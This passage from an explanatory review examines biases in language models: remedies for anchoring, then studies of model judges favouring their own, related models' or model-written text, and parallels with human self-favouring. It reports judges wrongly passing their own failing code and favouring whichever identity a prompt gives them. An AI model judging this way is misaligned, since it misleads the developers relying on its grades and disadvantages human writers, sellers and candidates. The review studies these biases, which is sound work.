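| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7 | 40.8 |

The last remedy, a form of guided reasoning, worked best for Llama. In Qwen it reduced anchoring after comparisons but increased it after unrelated numbers, so the total hardly changed. Other remedies also had uneven results. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one, which lowered the index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by about a tenth.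 With so few questions, this could be chance.

For people, one of the better remedies is to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer showed in 2000 that this reduced anchoring when car experts estimated the value of a used car. A simpler remedy is available for models, because software can delete the number from the prompt before it reaches the model, provided that someone has recognised it as irrelevant.

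The internal processes are harder to compare. Something like selective recall could occur in a model if an anchor made facts that fit it more likely to influence the answer. Low and high anchors would then call up different facts, possibly through the same connections, so the overlap that Owusu and colleagues found neither supports nor rules out selective recall. A test would have to show that a high anchor makes a model more likely to use facts that point to a high answer, as Englich and colleagues showed for incriminating arguments in lawyers. Experiments on the internal workings of models have so far traced the number itself, and a model that merely copied the number would also shift its answers in the same direction as people do.

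## Do models favour text written by themselves or by other models?

Language models often judge text written by models, including text they wrote themselves. Developers use one model to grade the answers of several, and a shop may use a model to write the product descriptions that a customer's AI assistant then compares. Researchers have claimed that model judges show three separate biases. Self-preference means that a judge favours its own output more than its quality warrants. Family preference means that a judge favours text by related models, such as others from the same developer. A shared preference for model-written text means that many models choose text by any model over text by a person.

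If GPT-4 compares its own product description with one written by a person and picks its own, the choice is consistent with all three claims. A fair judge would also make that choice if GPT-4's description were better. Distinguishing these explanations requires several writers, several judges and an independent measure of quality.

### Products, abstracts and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share a preference for model-written text. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are all now old. Each model wrote descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, abstracts for 100 scientific papers and plot summaries for 250 films. Each model then judged pairs of texts about the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and had to recommend a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or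 a film to watch. Every judge saw every pair in both orders.

The models had different amounts of information for the three tasks. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from the title and that list. For abstracts, they had the full paper. They also had a length limit, because without one their abstracts were two to three times as long as the originals. For films, they had only the title and year, so they relied on their training for everything else.

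The researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the model-written text, in per cent.

| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper abstracts | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

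Laurito and colleagues count as bias only how much more often models chose model-written text than people did. This gap is largest for products, at 53 percentage points for GPT-4's text and 37 for GPT-3.5's. For abstracts it is between 11 and 17 points. For films it is 12 points with GPT-4's summaries and disappears with GPT-3.5's.

The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. People could also say they had no preference, while the models were prompted to pick one. But the gap for products is too wide for these limitations to explain easily.

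Position bias probably hides part of the models' preference, because averaging over both orders moves the result closer to 50 per cent when a judge strongly favours one position. GPT-4 picked the first film 73 per cent of the time, and Llama picked the first product at the same rate.

### Better writing or a taste for model prose?

Yu (2025) raised two objections in the journal letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Nobody told the judges who had written the texts, so they may have reacted to style rather than to the author's identity. The models' texts may also have been better, especially if amateurs wrote the human ones.

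*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers that experts wrote most of the human texts. Online sellers often hire professional writers, and scientists write their abstracts carefully. The film summaries came from Wikipedia. The reply accepts that the judges may have reacted to style, in something like a halo effect, where one attractive feature improves the impression of everything else. But the style of a description doesn't make the product any better, and sellers who write their own descriptions lose customers whatever the reason for the judges' choices.

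The reply is convincing for products. People chose the models' descriptions well under half the time, so any advantage in quality wasn't apparent to human readers. The models also had no facts about the products beyond those in the human text. The reply is weaker for abstracts, where people also tended to choose GPT-4's version, and for films, where the summaries could differ in content as well as style.

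Human taste is not a perfect standard of quality, since six people may share an odd dislike. Yu suggests that models may favour efficient communication. Kulveit and colleagues reply that "effective" loses its meaning if it no longer refers to human readers. If it means effective at persuading models, Yu's suggestion describes the same finding in different words.

### Does each model prefer its own text?

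The same five models acted as writers and judges, so the results can also show whether each model favours its own writing in particular. The results fit in a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Each cell gives the share of choices in which the judge preferred the writer's text to the human text, and the diagonal cells show models judging their own text. Here is a smaller grid with invented numbers.

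| Writer | GPT-4 judging | Llama judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Llama | 0.70 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 and Llama show no added preference for their own text. GPT-4 chooses its own text 90 per cent of the time, but Llama chooses GPT-4's text almost as often, and more often than its own. On average, the two models choose their own text 79 per cent of the time and each other's text at the same rate.

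Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this reasoning to the three five-by-five grids, which he rebuilt from 21,828 choices in the researchers' public files. He describes the share in the row of writer i and the column of judge j as

y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + e

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how attractive writer i's text is to every judge, and bⱼ is how much judge j favours model-written text in general. The bracket is 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, and e is noise. The own-model term γ is the extra share a model gives its own text. Every writer and every judge appears once on the diagonal, so the other terms cancel, and γ is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the remaining cells.

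| | Judging own text | Judging other models' text | Own-model term | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

To test these differences, Żatuchin reassigned the names of the five judges in all 120 possible ways and recalculated γ each time. If it makes no difference who wrote a text, the true assignment should not stand out. For the three grids together, 17 of the 120 assignments gave a γ at least as large as the true assignment did, so chance could easily explain the result. In 4 of 15 rows, the model that most favoured a writer's text was the writer itself, compared with 3 expected by chance.

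The test had a 97 per cent chance of detecting an own-model term of 0.05, but it could have missed an effect below about 0.04. Even an effect of that size would be small next to the shared preference. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people chose them 36 per cent of the time.

The cells varied about four times as much as they would if every choice were independent. A less careful analysis that assumed independence would have put the pooled effect nearly four standard errors from zero and found self-preference. The variation was greatest for films. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three separate runs, the share for GPT-4's text was 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70.

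Position bias also distorted the results in individual cells. In the 27 cells for which the files record the position chosen, order decided a median of 40 per cent of the pairs. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, order decided 72 per cent of pairs, against an average of 26 per cent when the other four models judged them. As a result, Llama chose its own text 19.5 points less often than the others chose it. After Żatuchin removed the pairs that order had decided, Llama chose it 1.9 points more often. The same correction reduced Mixtral's apparent self-preference from 12.1 points to 0.2. Żatuchin could check only four rows this way, but in those rows position bias neither created nor hid an average own-model effect.

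All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. But a study of AI search engines by Wu, Zhong and colleagues, which Żatuchin cites, suggests that newer models still have similar preferences. It found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79 to 84 per cent of their rules for preferring web content.

Żatuchin also declares a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and such a business has a stake in whether every model can favour the same text. The data are public, though, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

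He ran the same test on a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues and got a much larger own-model term, +0.148. In that experiment, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. A passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats the answer the model would already give, so the model may favour the passage because it agrees with that answer. Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions largely avoid this problem, because both texts are based on the same facts.

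### When a model is right to prefer itself

In many tests of self-preference, a model judges its own answer against another model's answer to the same question. A model that answers well should often choose its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that when strong models chose their own answers on tasks that could be checked, the choice was mostly justified because those answers were correct.

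Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the votes a judge deserves from those it does not. An answer key, or a panel of other models, determines which answer is better. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Let LSP, for legitimate self-preference, be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when it is better, and ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, the probability that it does so when its answer is worse. The judge's total share of votes for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting the share it deserves, Acc, gives

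Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The part before the minus sign is the votes the judge gave itself wrongly, and the part after it is the votes it wrongly gave away. Suppose the judge's answer is better in 70 per cent of comparisons, and it votes for itself in 90 per cent of those and in 40 per cent of the rest. Then Acc is 0.7, LSP is 0.9 and ILSP is 0.4, so the bias is

0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05

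The judge votes for itself 75 per cent of the time and deserves 70.

Even this figure can make incompetence look like self-preference. A judge that chooses at random has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers are better in only 30 per cent of comparisons, the result is +0.20, which looks like self-preference; if they are better in 70 per cent, it is −0.20, which looks like bias against itself. ILSP alone has the same defect, since a random judge votes for half of its own inferior answers without favouring them. The problem is serious in practice because a model that cannot answer a question often cannot recognise a good answer to it either.

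### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. For each question on which the judge's answer was inferior, they found another model's answer that was also inferior to the same reference answer. The judge compared each of the two with the reference, and the researchers subtracted one probability from the other:

excess = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

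A judge that picks at random scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it should. Repeating four earlier studies with this control gave 54 combinations of judge and test. The table shows the scores for six of them, in percentage points.

| Judge | Test | Votes for own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General requests | 43.5 | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5 | −7.6 |
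| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4 | One-sentence news summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |

The tiny Qwen model chose as if at random. It voted for itself more often than Gemma-2-9B did, but of the two only Gemma shows self-preference, because Gemma voted for itself much more often than for other models' inferior answers. Llama-3.3-70B favoured itself on general knowledge but not in mathematics. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own inferior ones, although some of the best-known early evidence for self-preference came from GPT-4's summaries.

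The excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations, and zero or negative in 21. The paper describes its headline figure of 89.6 per cent in two ways. The abstract presents it as the share of self-preference covered by the results that remain significant, while the introduction presents it as the average share that the judges' uncertainty accounts for. The detailed results fit the introduction. The figure is the average fall from the raw rate to the excess in 50 combinations, leaving out the four on news summaries. Including them raises it to 93.5 per cent.

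Both percentages come from a calculation that starts by counting every vote for a judge's own inferior answer as self-preference, although an unbiased judge would also cast some of those votes by mistake. They therefore do not mean that nine tenths of all bias was not real. The plain averages are easier to interpret. In the same 50 combinations, the judges voted for their own inferior answer about 39 per cent of the time and for another model's inferior answer about 34 per cent of the time, an average excess of about five points, with large differences between judges.

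The control has weaknesses too. Two answers can both be inferior without being equally bad, and the judge might reject the other model's answer because its mistake is more obvious. The results were similar, though less precise, when the researchers used only answers with the same mistake, or only models of similar ability. On open-ended tasks, other models decided which answer was better, and they may have their own biases. Large models also make few mistakes to study, so Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points in mathematics is based on only 20 questions.

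Asking a judge to reason step by step before voting does not reliably reduce self-preference. With the control in place, it lowered self-preference in some judges and raised it in several Qwen models.

### Opposite results from different models

Another test uses pairs of equally good answers, so that a fair judge would have no reason to favour either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 requests. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast, all from 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

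LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1 per cent of pairs. When both answers were by other models, it chose a given answer in both orders 43.4 per cent of the time. Its score is the difference between these rates, +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −22.9 points, with corresponding rates of 19.3 and 42.2 per cent. Eight models had positive scores, nine had negative scores and three were close to zero.

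The subtraction leaves general preferences for a style in the score, although Yang and colleagues say it removes them. Their baseline counts each answer in a pair as the given one in turn. If the judge likes long answers, for example, it chooses the long one both times and never the short one, and the two rates average out. The baseline therefore measures how consistent the judge is, and has a maximum of 50 per cent. If every model likes the way LongCat writes, LongCat will score above its baseline without favouring itself. Likewise, Claude's score could mean that its answers have a style that most judges dislike. To separate self-preference from a shared taste in style, one would have to know how often the other judges chose the same answers, as in Żatuchin's grids.

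The paired answers may not have been equal, either. The two graders' marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap the researchers allowed between paired answers.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that can read images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and scored the captions from all twelve, including its own. The researchers adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and how well each writer did with all the judges. After this adjustment, all twelve models scored their own captions above average, whether or not they could consult captions written by people.

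That is good evidence that these models favour their own captions, but it does not show by how much. The adjustment expresses each score in standard deviations from the average that the twelve judges gave the same writer. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest adjusted score, 3.02, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with twelve judges. A judge can reach such a score by rating a writer only slightly higher than the other eleven judges do, if those eleven nearly agree.

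*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models as judges and found that some favoured their own text while others marked it down. GPT-4o rated itself 38 per cent lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90 per cent higher. These were chess-style ratings, which have no natural zero, so the direction of each difference means more than the percentage.

A model that prefers its own text might also resist corrections to it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this with instructions that a simple program can check, such as writing without commas. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the error. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a different model judged the same draft afresh.

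Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 per cent of the good edits, while other models rejected 20.4 per cent. Models were therefore, if anything, more willing to accept corrections to their own text. The difference could be chance. It also depends on how strict the other models were, since their rejection rates ranged from 9 to 44 per cent, while the writers' rates stayed close to 15. Guey and Bougault cannot exclude an effect of up to about 13 points. They tested only mid-range models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and judging whether a comma is missing leaves less room for taste than judging an essay.

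Self-preference seems to vary by model and task, and some models underrate their own work. A developer who wants to use a model as a judge therefore has to test that particular model.

### Related models

Excluding a judge's own output from a comparison does not guarantee fairness if the judge favours text from other models in its family. Żatuchin reviews several studies of this bias. Awuni and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models and never let a judge score its own output. After adjusting for how well each family's text scored in general, they found that judges favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues used doctors' judgements of medical answers as the standard and found a same-family advantage of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models.

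Models can also be related through training. Developers often train a new model on a stronger model's answers and then use the stronger model to judge the new one. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage. They found that judges favour models trained on their answers, as well as models from the same family. A high score from such a judge may partly reflect how well the new model imitates it.

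The image captions gave similar results. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the twelve scores they gave each other were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, which had inherited parts of its training. However, Koyama and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favoured each other. Since OpenAI does not publish its training data, outsiders cannot tell whether the two models learned from similar material.

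The grids from Laurito and colleagues' experiment provide little evidence on whether models favour text from the same developer's other models. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a developer, and they chose each other's text slightly less often than the other terms predicted. Each grid has only two cells for this pair, so the result is compatible with a family effect of the size that Awuni and colleagues measured.

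A common precaution is to average the verdicts of several unrelated judges. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, and the panel showed much less preference for any one writer than the individual judges did. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for model-written text over human text.

### What rewriting removes

If a judge reacts to style, one remedy is to rewrite both texts in the same style before it compares them. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in 2025, and Żatuchin reports that it reduced self-preference by a third to a half. They measured self-preference against independent verdicts on which answer was better. Suppose those verdicts favour a judge's own answer in 50 per cent of comparisons, but the judge chooses it in 60 per cent. After rewriting, the judge would choose its own answer in roughly 55 to 57 per cent.

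Rewriting removes cues such as favourite phrases, sentence rhythm and layout. These cues could matter because the judge recognises its own writing or only because the style is familiar to it, and rewriting would weaken both effects. Rewriting keeps the content, including the choice of facts, the order of the argument and any mistakes. A judge that treats a false claim as true will still prefer the answer that repeats it, whatever the style. That may explain some of the self-preference that remains after rewriting, though rewriting can also miss some of the cues.

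Rewriting both texts in the same style hides a real difference if the judge is supposed to assess the writing and one essay is clear while the other is muddled. A fall in preference after rewriting therefore shows that style influenced the judge, but some of that influence may have been justified. The rewriter may also add errors or leave out details, and if it is a language model, the human text becomes model-written as well.

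When a model chooses between two products, the wording of their descriptions should matter little. A shopping assistant could reduce both descriptions to lists of features, as GPT-4 did when Laurito and colleagues prepared their texts, and choose between the lists. Laurito and colleagues did not test whether this makes models' choices fairer, and the lists would still have to include the same kinds of facts about each product.

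## Is a model's self-preference like human self-favouring?

Some model judges favour their own answers even after researchers control for quality, and papers describe this with terms from human psychology, such as "narcissist" and "self-love". But people favour themselves in several ways, with different causes. They may like a tune because they have heard it before, or overvalue a shelf because they built it. Each has a possible counterpart in models, and experiments can partly distinguish between them.

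### Four kinds of favouring in people

People tend to like what is familiar or easy to process. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc flashed irregular shapes at people for a thousandth of a second each. Afterwards, people could not tell these shapes from new ones, but when asked whether they liked an old shape or a new one better, they chose the old one about 60 per cent of the time. So familiarity can affect what people like even when they don't recognise what they have seen. The general effect of repeated exposure has held up well, but some related claims have not, such as the idea that hard-to-read print makes people reason more carefully.

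People also like what resembles them. Donn Byrne found in 1961 that students liked a stranger better if the stranger's questionnaire answers, which Byrne had invented, showed attitudes like their own. In 1985 Jozef Nuttin reported that people even prefer the letters in their own names. This name-letter effect replicates, but it is doubtful that names also influence careers. Brett Pelham and colleagues argued in 2002 that they do, and that men called Dennis, for example, are more likely to become dentists. Uri Simonsohn showed in 2011 that other causes, such as changes in the popularity of names, could explain much of the evidence.

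Even a trivial grouping can lead people to favour their own group. In a 1971 experiment, Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they were being grouped by their taste in paintings, but assigned them at random. When the boys divided money between anonymous others, they tended to give more to members of their own group. Overrating one's own work is a separate bias. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely reported in 2012 that people who had folded paper animals bid about 23 cents for their own, while other people offered 5 cents for them. Later experiments have reproduced both findings, though psychologists disagree about the causes. People do not always overrate themselves. Justin Kruger found in 1999 that they tend to rate themselves below average at difficult skills such as juggling.

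### Familiar wording

The nearest thing to familiarity in a model is low perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives the text's N tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

Four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists of tokens to which the model gave high probabilities.

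*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested whether this explains self-preference. Eight models, all now out of date, judged pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. GPT-4 showed the strongest bias. It agreed with people in 94.5 per cent of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5 per cent of those where they preferred the other model's. This gap probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 per cent of the pairs that included one, so the few votes against it may include many close calls.

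The researchers then compared the perplexities of the two answers in each pair. Four of the six judges they could test favoured the more familiar answer more strongly than people did, and did so about equally whether or not one of the answers was their own. This resembles the experiment with the flashed shapes, since a judge could favour its own text this way without recognising it. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, whose bias most needed explaining.

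Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twelve models judged their own and one another's answers, one requirement at a time. The requirements included instructions that a program can check, tests that code had to pass, and criteria for good medical advice. For requirements that an answer had failed, the researchers divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

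When the comparison for nine open-weight judges was limited to the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for the checkable instructions. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain the effect in code, although the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval 1.10 to 2.61). It may explain the effect for instructions, where the same judges had a ratio of about 1.1 without this restriction. The restriction is also only a coarse control for familiarity, because a judge's own answers may still be the most familiar within that quarter.

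Comparisons between languages also suggest that familiarity explains only part of a judge's preference. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between answers in different languages. One judge's preference, that of M-Prometheus-14B, correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

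### Repeating the same mistake

In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 per cent of the tests that its own programs had failed, but only 1.9 per cent of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. This ratio of 20 was the largest in the study. A simpler explanation than vanity is that a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it in the same way when checking the program.

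The results for GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, support this. It wrongly passed about 20 per cent of the tests it had failed itself and 3 per cent of those failed by unrelated models, but the published ratios imply about 30 per cent for those failed by GPT-5. It was more lenient towards a related model than towards itself. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot because it is the stronger programmer. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, on tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still between 5 and 12. But two models can fail the same test by making different mistakes, so GPT-5 could still have repeated its own misreading.

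In 1993 Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton found a similar difficulty in people, who noticed fewer errors in their own essays than in other people's, apparently because they knew the text too well. This is a closer match to the models' behaviour than the paper animals, whose makers probably valued the effort they had put in. A model that judges its answer in a new conversation has no memory of effort. Even when the draft was in the same conversation, Guey and Bougault found no sign that models resisted corrections to their own work. The leniency towards a related model looks more like Byrne's finding about similar strangers, though it may come from shared errors rather than liking.

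### Recognising its own text

Someone who overvalues a shelf he built remembers building it, but a model in a new conversation has to infer who wrote a text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this "amnesic" attribution because the model relies on statistical regularities in the text, while a person could also use memory.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When shown one of its own summaries alongside another, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles, which raised their accuracy at this task above 90 per cent. Across the versions produced by different training, the better a model recognised its own summaries,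 the more it preferred them.

The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that self-recognition causes self-preference. Both scores came from choices between the same kinds of summaries, so a model trained to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote might keep picking it when asked which is better. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line, so something other than recognition training could also move the two scores together.

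Recognition is also much worse in harder tests. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, say whether they had written a given text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always said no would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Average accuracy was 82 per cent for texts of about 100 words and 72 per cent for texts of about 500. When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10 or 11 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 per cent of the texts.

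These answers may understate what the models can detect. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should not claim a text without being certain. Choosing between two summaries is also easier than judging one text on its own. Another problem is that the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude when guessing. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) describes a related "quality heuristic", in which models tend to call a text their own if they rate it highly. Preference would then produce apparent recognition, rather than recognition producing preference.

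This makes another result from Pombal and colleagues hard to interpret. They asked each of the nine open-weight judges whether it had written each answer. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the answers that judges correctly claimed and 0.72 for those they did not. For medical advice it was 1.01 against 0.78, and for instructions 1.16 against 1.09. Recognition could explain the large gap for code, but so could the quality heuristic, since a judge that mistakes bad code for good would be more likely both to claim it and to pass it. A better test would also check whether the judge is just as lenient with other models' programs that it wrongly claims. If it is, actual authorship does not explain the leniency.

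### A name or a label in the prompt

If believing that a text is its own is enough to make a model favour it, researchers can supply that belief directly. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments on eight models. In the main task, a model had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each of sixteen words, half pleasant ("love", "peace") and half unpleasant ("war", "hate"). A score of 1 means the model gave its own name all the pleasant words and the rival all the unpleasant ones, and 0.5 means no preference.

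In their public chat versions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98. But GPT-4o showed no preference when the researchers used the version for programmers, which lacks the chat version's opening instruction that the model is ChatGPT. They then added a line giving it either its true identity or the rival's.

| Identity given to GPT-4o | Score for GPT against Gemini | Score for GPT against Claude |
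|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| The rival model | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The preference followed the name almost perfectly. It also extended to the company that made the named model and to an invented model called Kingo, so existing reputations cannot explain all of it. The effect was weaker in Gemini 2.0 Flash. When that model was given ChatGPT's identity, it scored 0.56 for Gemini against GPT, so its preference for Gemini disappeared but did not reverse.

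The effect on decisions was smaller. When its identity was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When its identity was Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. The paper calls such effects large because it divides each gap by the spread of the answers, and repeated answers from one model vary very little. These effect sizes are therefore not comparable with those from groups of people.

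*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the label from that of the author without naming any model. Ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, so the selections contained none of their own prose. When the judges later scored the selections without labels, any self-preference was close to zero once the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that used little of the scale. This doesn't rule out a preference for familiar wording, because every model used the same sentences.

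The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with no label, and the "another model" label lowered them by about 0.28, so most of the gap came from judges marking down selections attributed to other models.

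This resembles Tajfel's experiment, because a label with no useful information changed how the judges treated two equivalent options. But the favoured group can't be language models in general, since the judges marked down options labelled "another language model". The self label also had mixed effects when Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, raising scores for novelty but slightly lowering those for feasibility.

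Other tests with labels found little or no self-preference. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents, Claude and Codex, did not grade code more favourably when it carried their own company's label. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling judges Claude had written a transcript changed the scores that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 gave by less than 0.2 points out of ten. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism.

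### Narcissism or a role?

In people, narcissism is a lasting trait that includes an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration. None of these experiments tests for it. A judge that favours predictable wording would favour the same text whoever wrote it, and a judge that repeats a misreading need not value itself. Panickssery and colleagues avoid implying narcissism by using "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged the text.

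The term "self-love" also suggests a motive. A 1999 meta-analysis by Keith Campbell and Constantine Sedikides found that people explain events in more self-serving ways when something threatens their self-image. In a comparable test, researchers would criticise a model and check whether it then favoured its own work more strongly over equally good work by others.

The identity experiments fit role-playing better than human-like self-love, because the models' preference shifted to a rival after one sentence assigned them a different identity. Lehr and colleagues reject this explanation, while stressing that their results do not imply sentience. When they told the models to be neutral and unbiased, the share of judgements favouring the option linked to the assigned identity fell only from 65.6 to 64.9 per cent. Models also paired words like "me" with pleasant words when they had no assigned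 identity. However, a model told to be neutral has not been told to stop answering as ChatGPT, and a model could learn to pair "me" with pleasant words from texts by people who speak well of themselves.

It may not matter whether the model is only playing a role. If a company's chatbot has the same name in every conversation and always favours that name, a job candidate who criticised the chatbot loses just as much either way. One can go further and argue, in the spirit of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that a disposition is just a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances, so a role the model never stops playing would be a disposition.

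This is right about the harm, but the explanation still matters for predicting when the bias will appear and deciding how to remove it. Taking the name out of the prompt removed GPT-4o's preference in the word task, but it would not remove a shared misreading of a programming problem. Some of a model's reactions to its own text also do not depend on the role. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers gave several models the same character, such as a pirate, and had them read text that they or the other models had written in that character. Even then, each model's predictions of the next token were more certain after its own text than after the others' text. A company can hide labels and names from a judge, but it needs an independent check, such as running the code, to catch mistakes that the judge shares with the author.

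## What does a resemblance to human bias establish?

Irrelevant numbers and the order of options can sway both people and language models, and some models favour their own work, as people often do. Someone might conclude from these similarities, for example, that models think as people do, or that they picked up their biases from human writing. These conclusions rest on an argument from analogy, which infers that if two things are alike in some respects and one has a further property, the other probably has it too. The strength of the argument depends on how closely the known similarities are connected to the further property.

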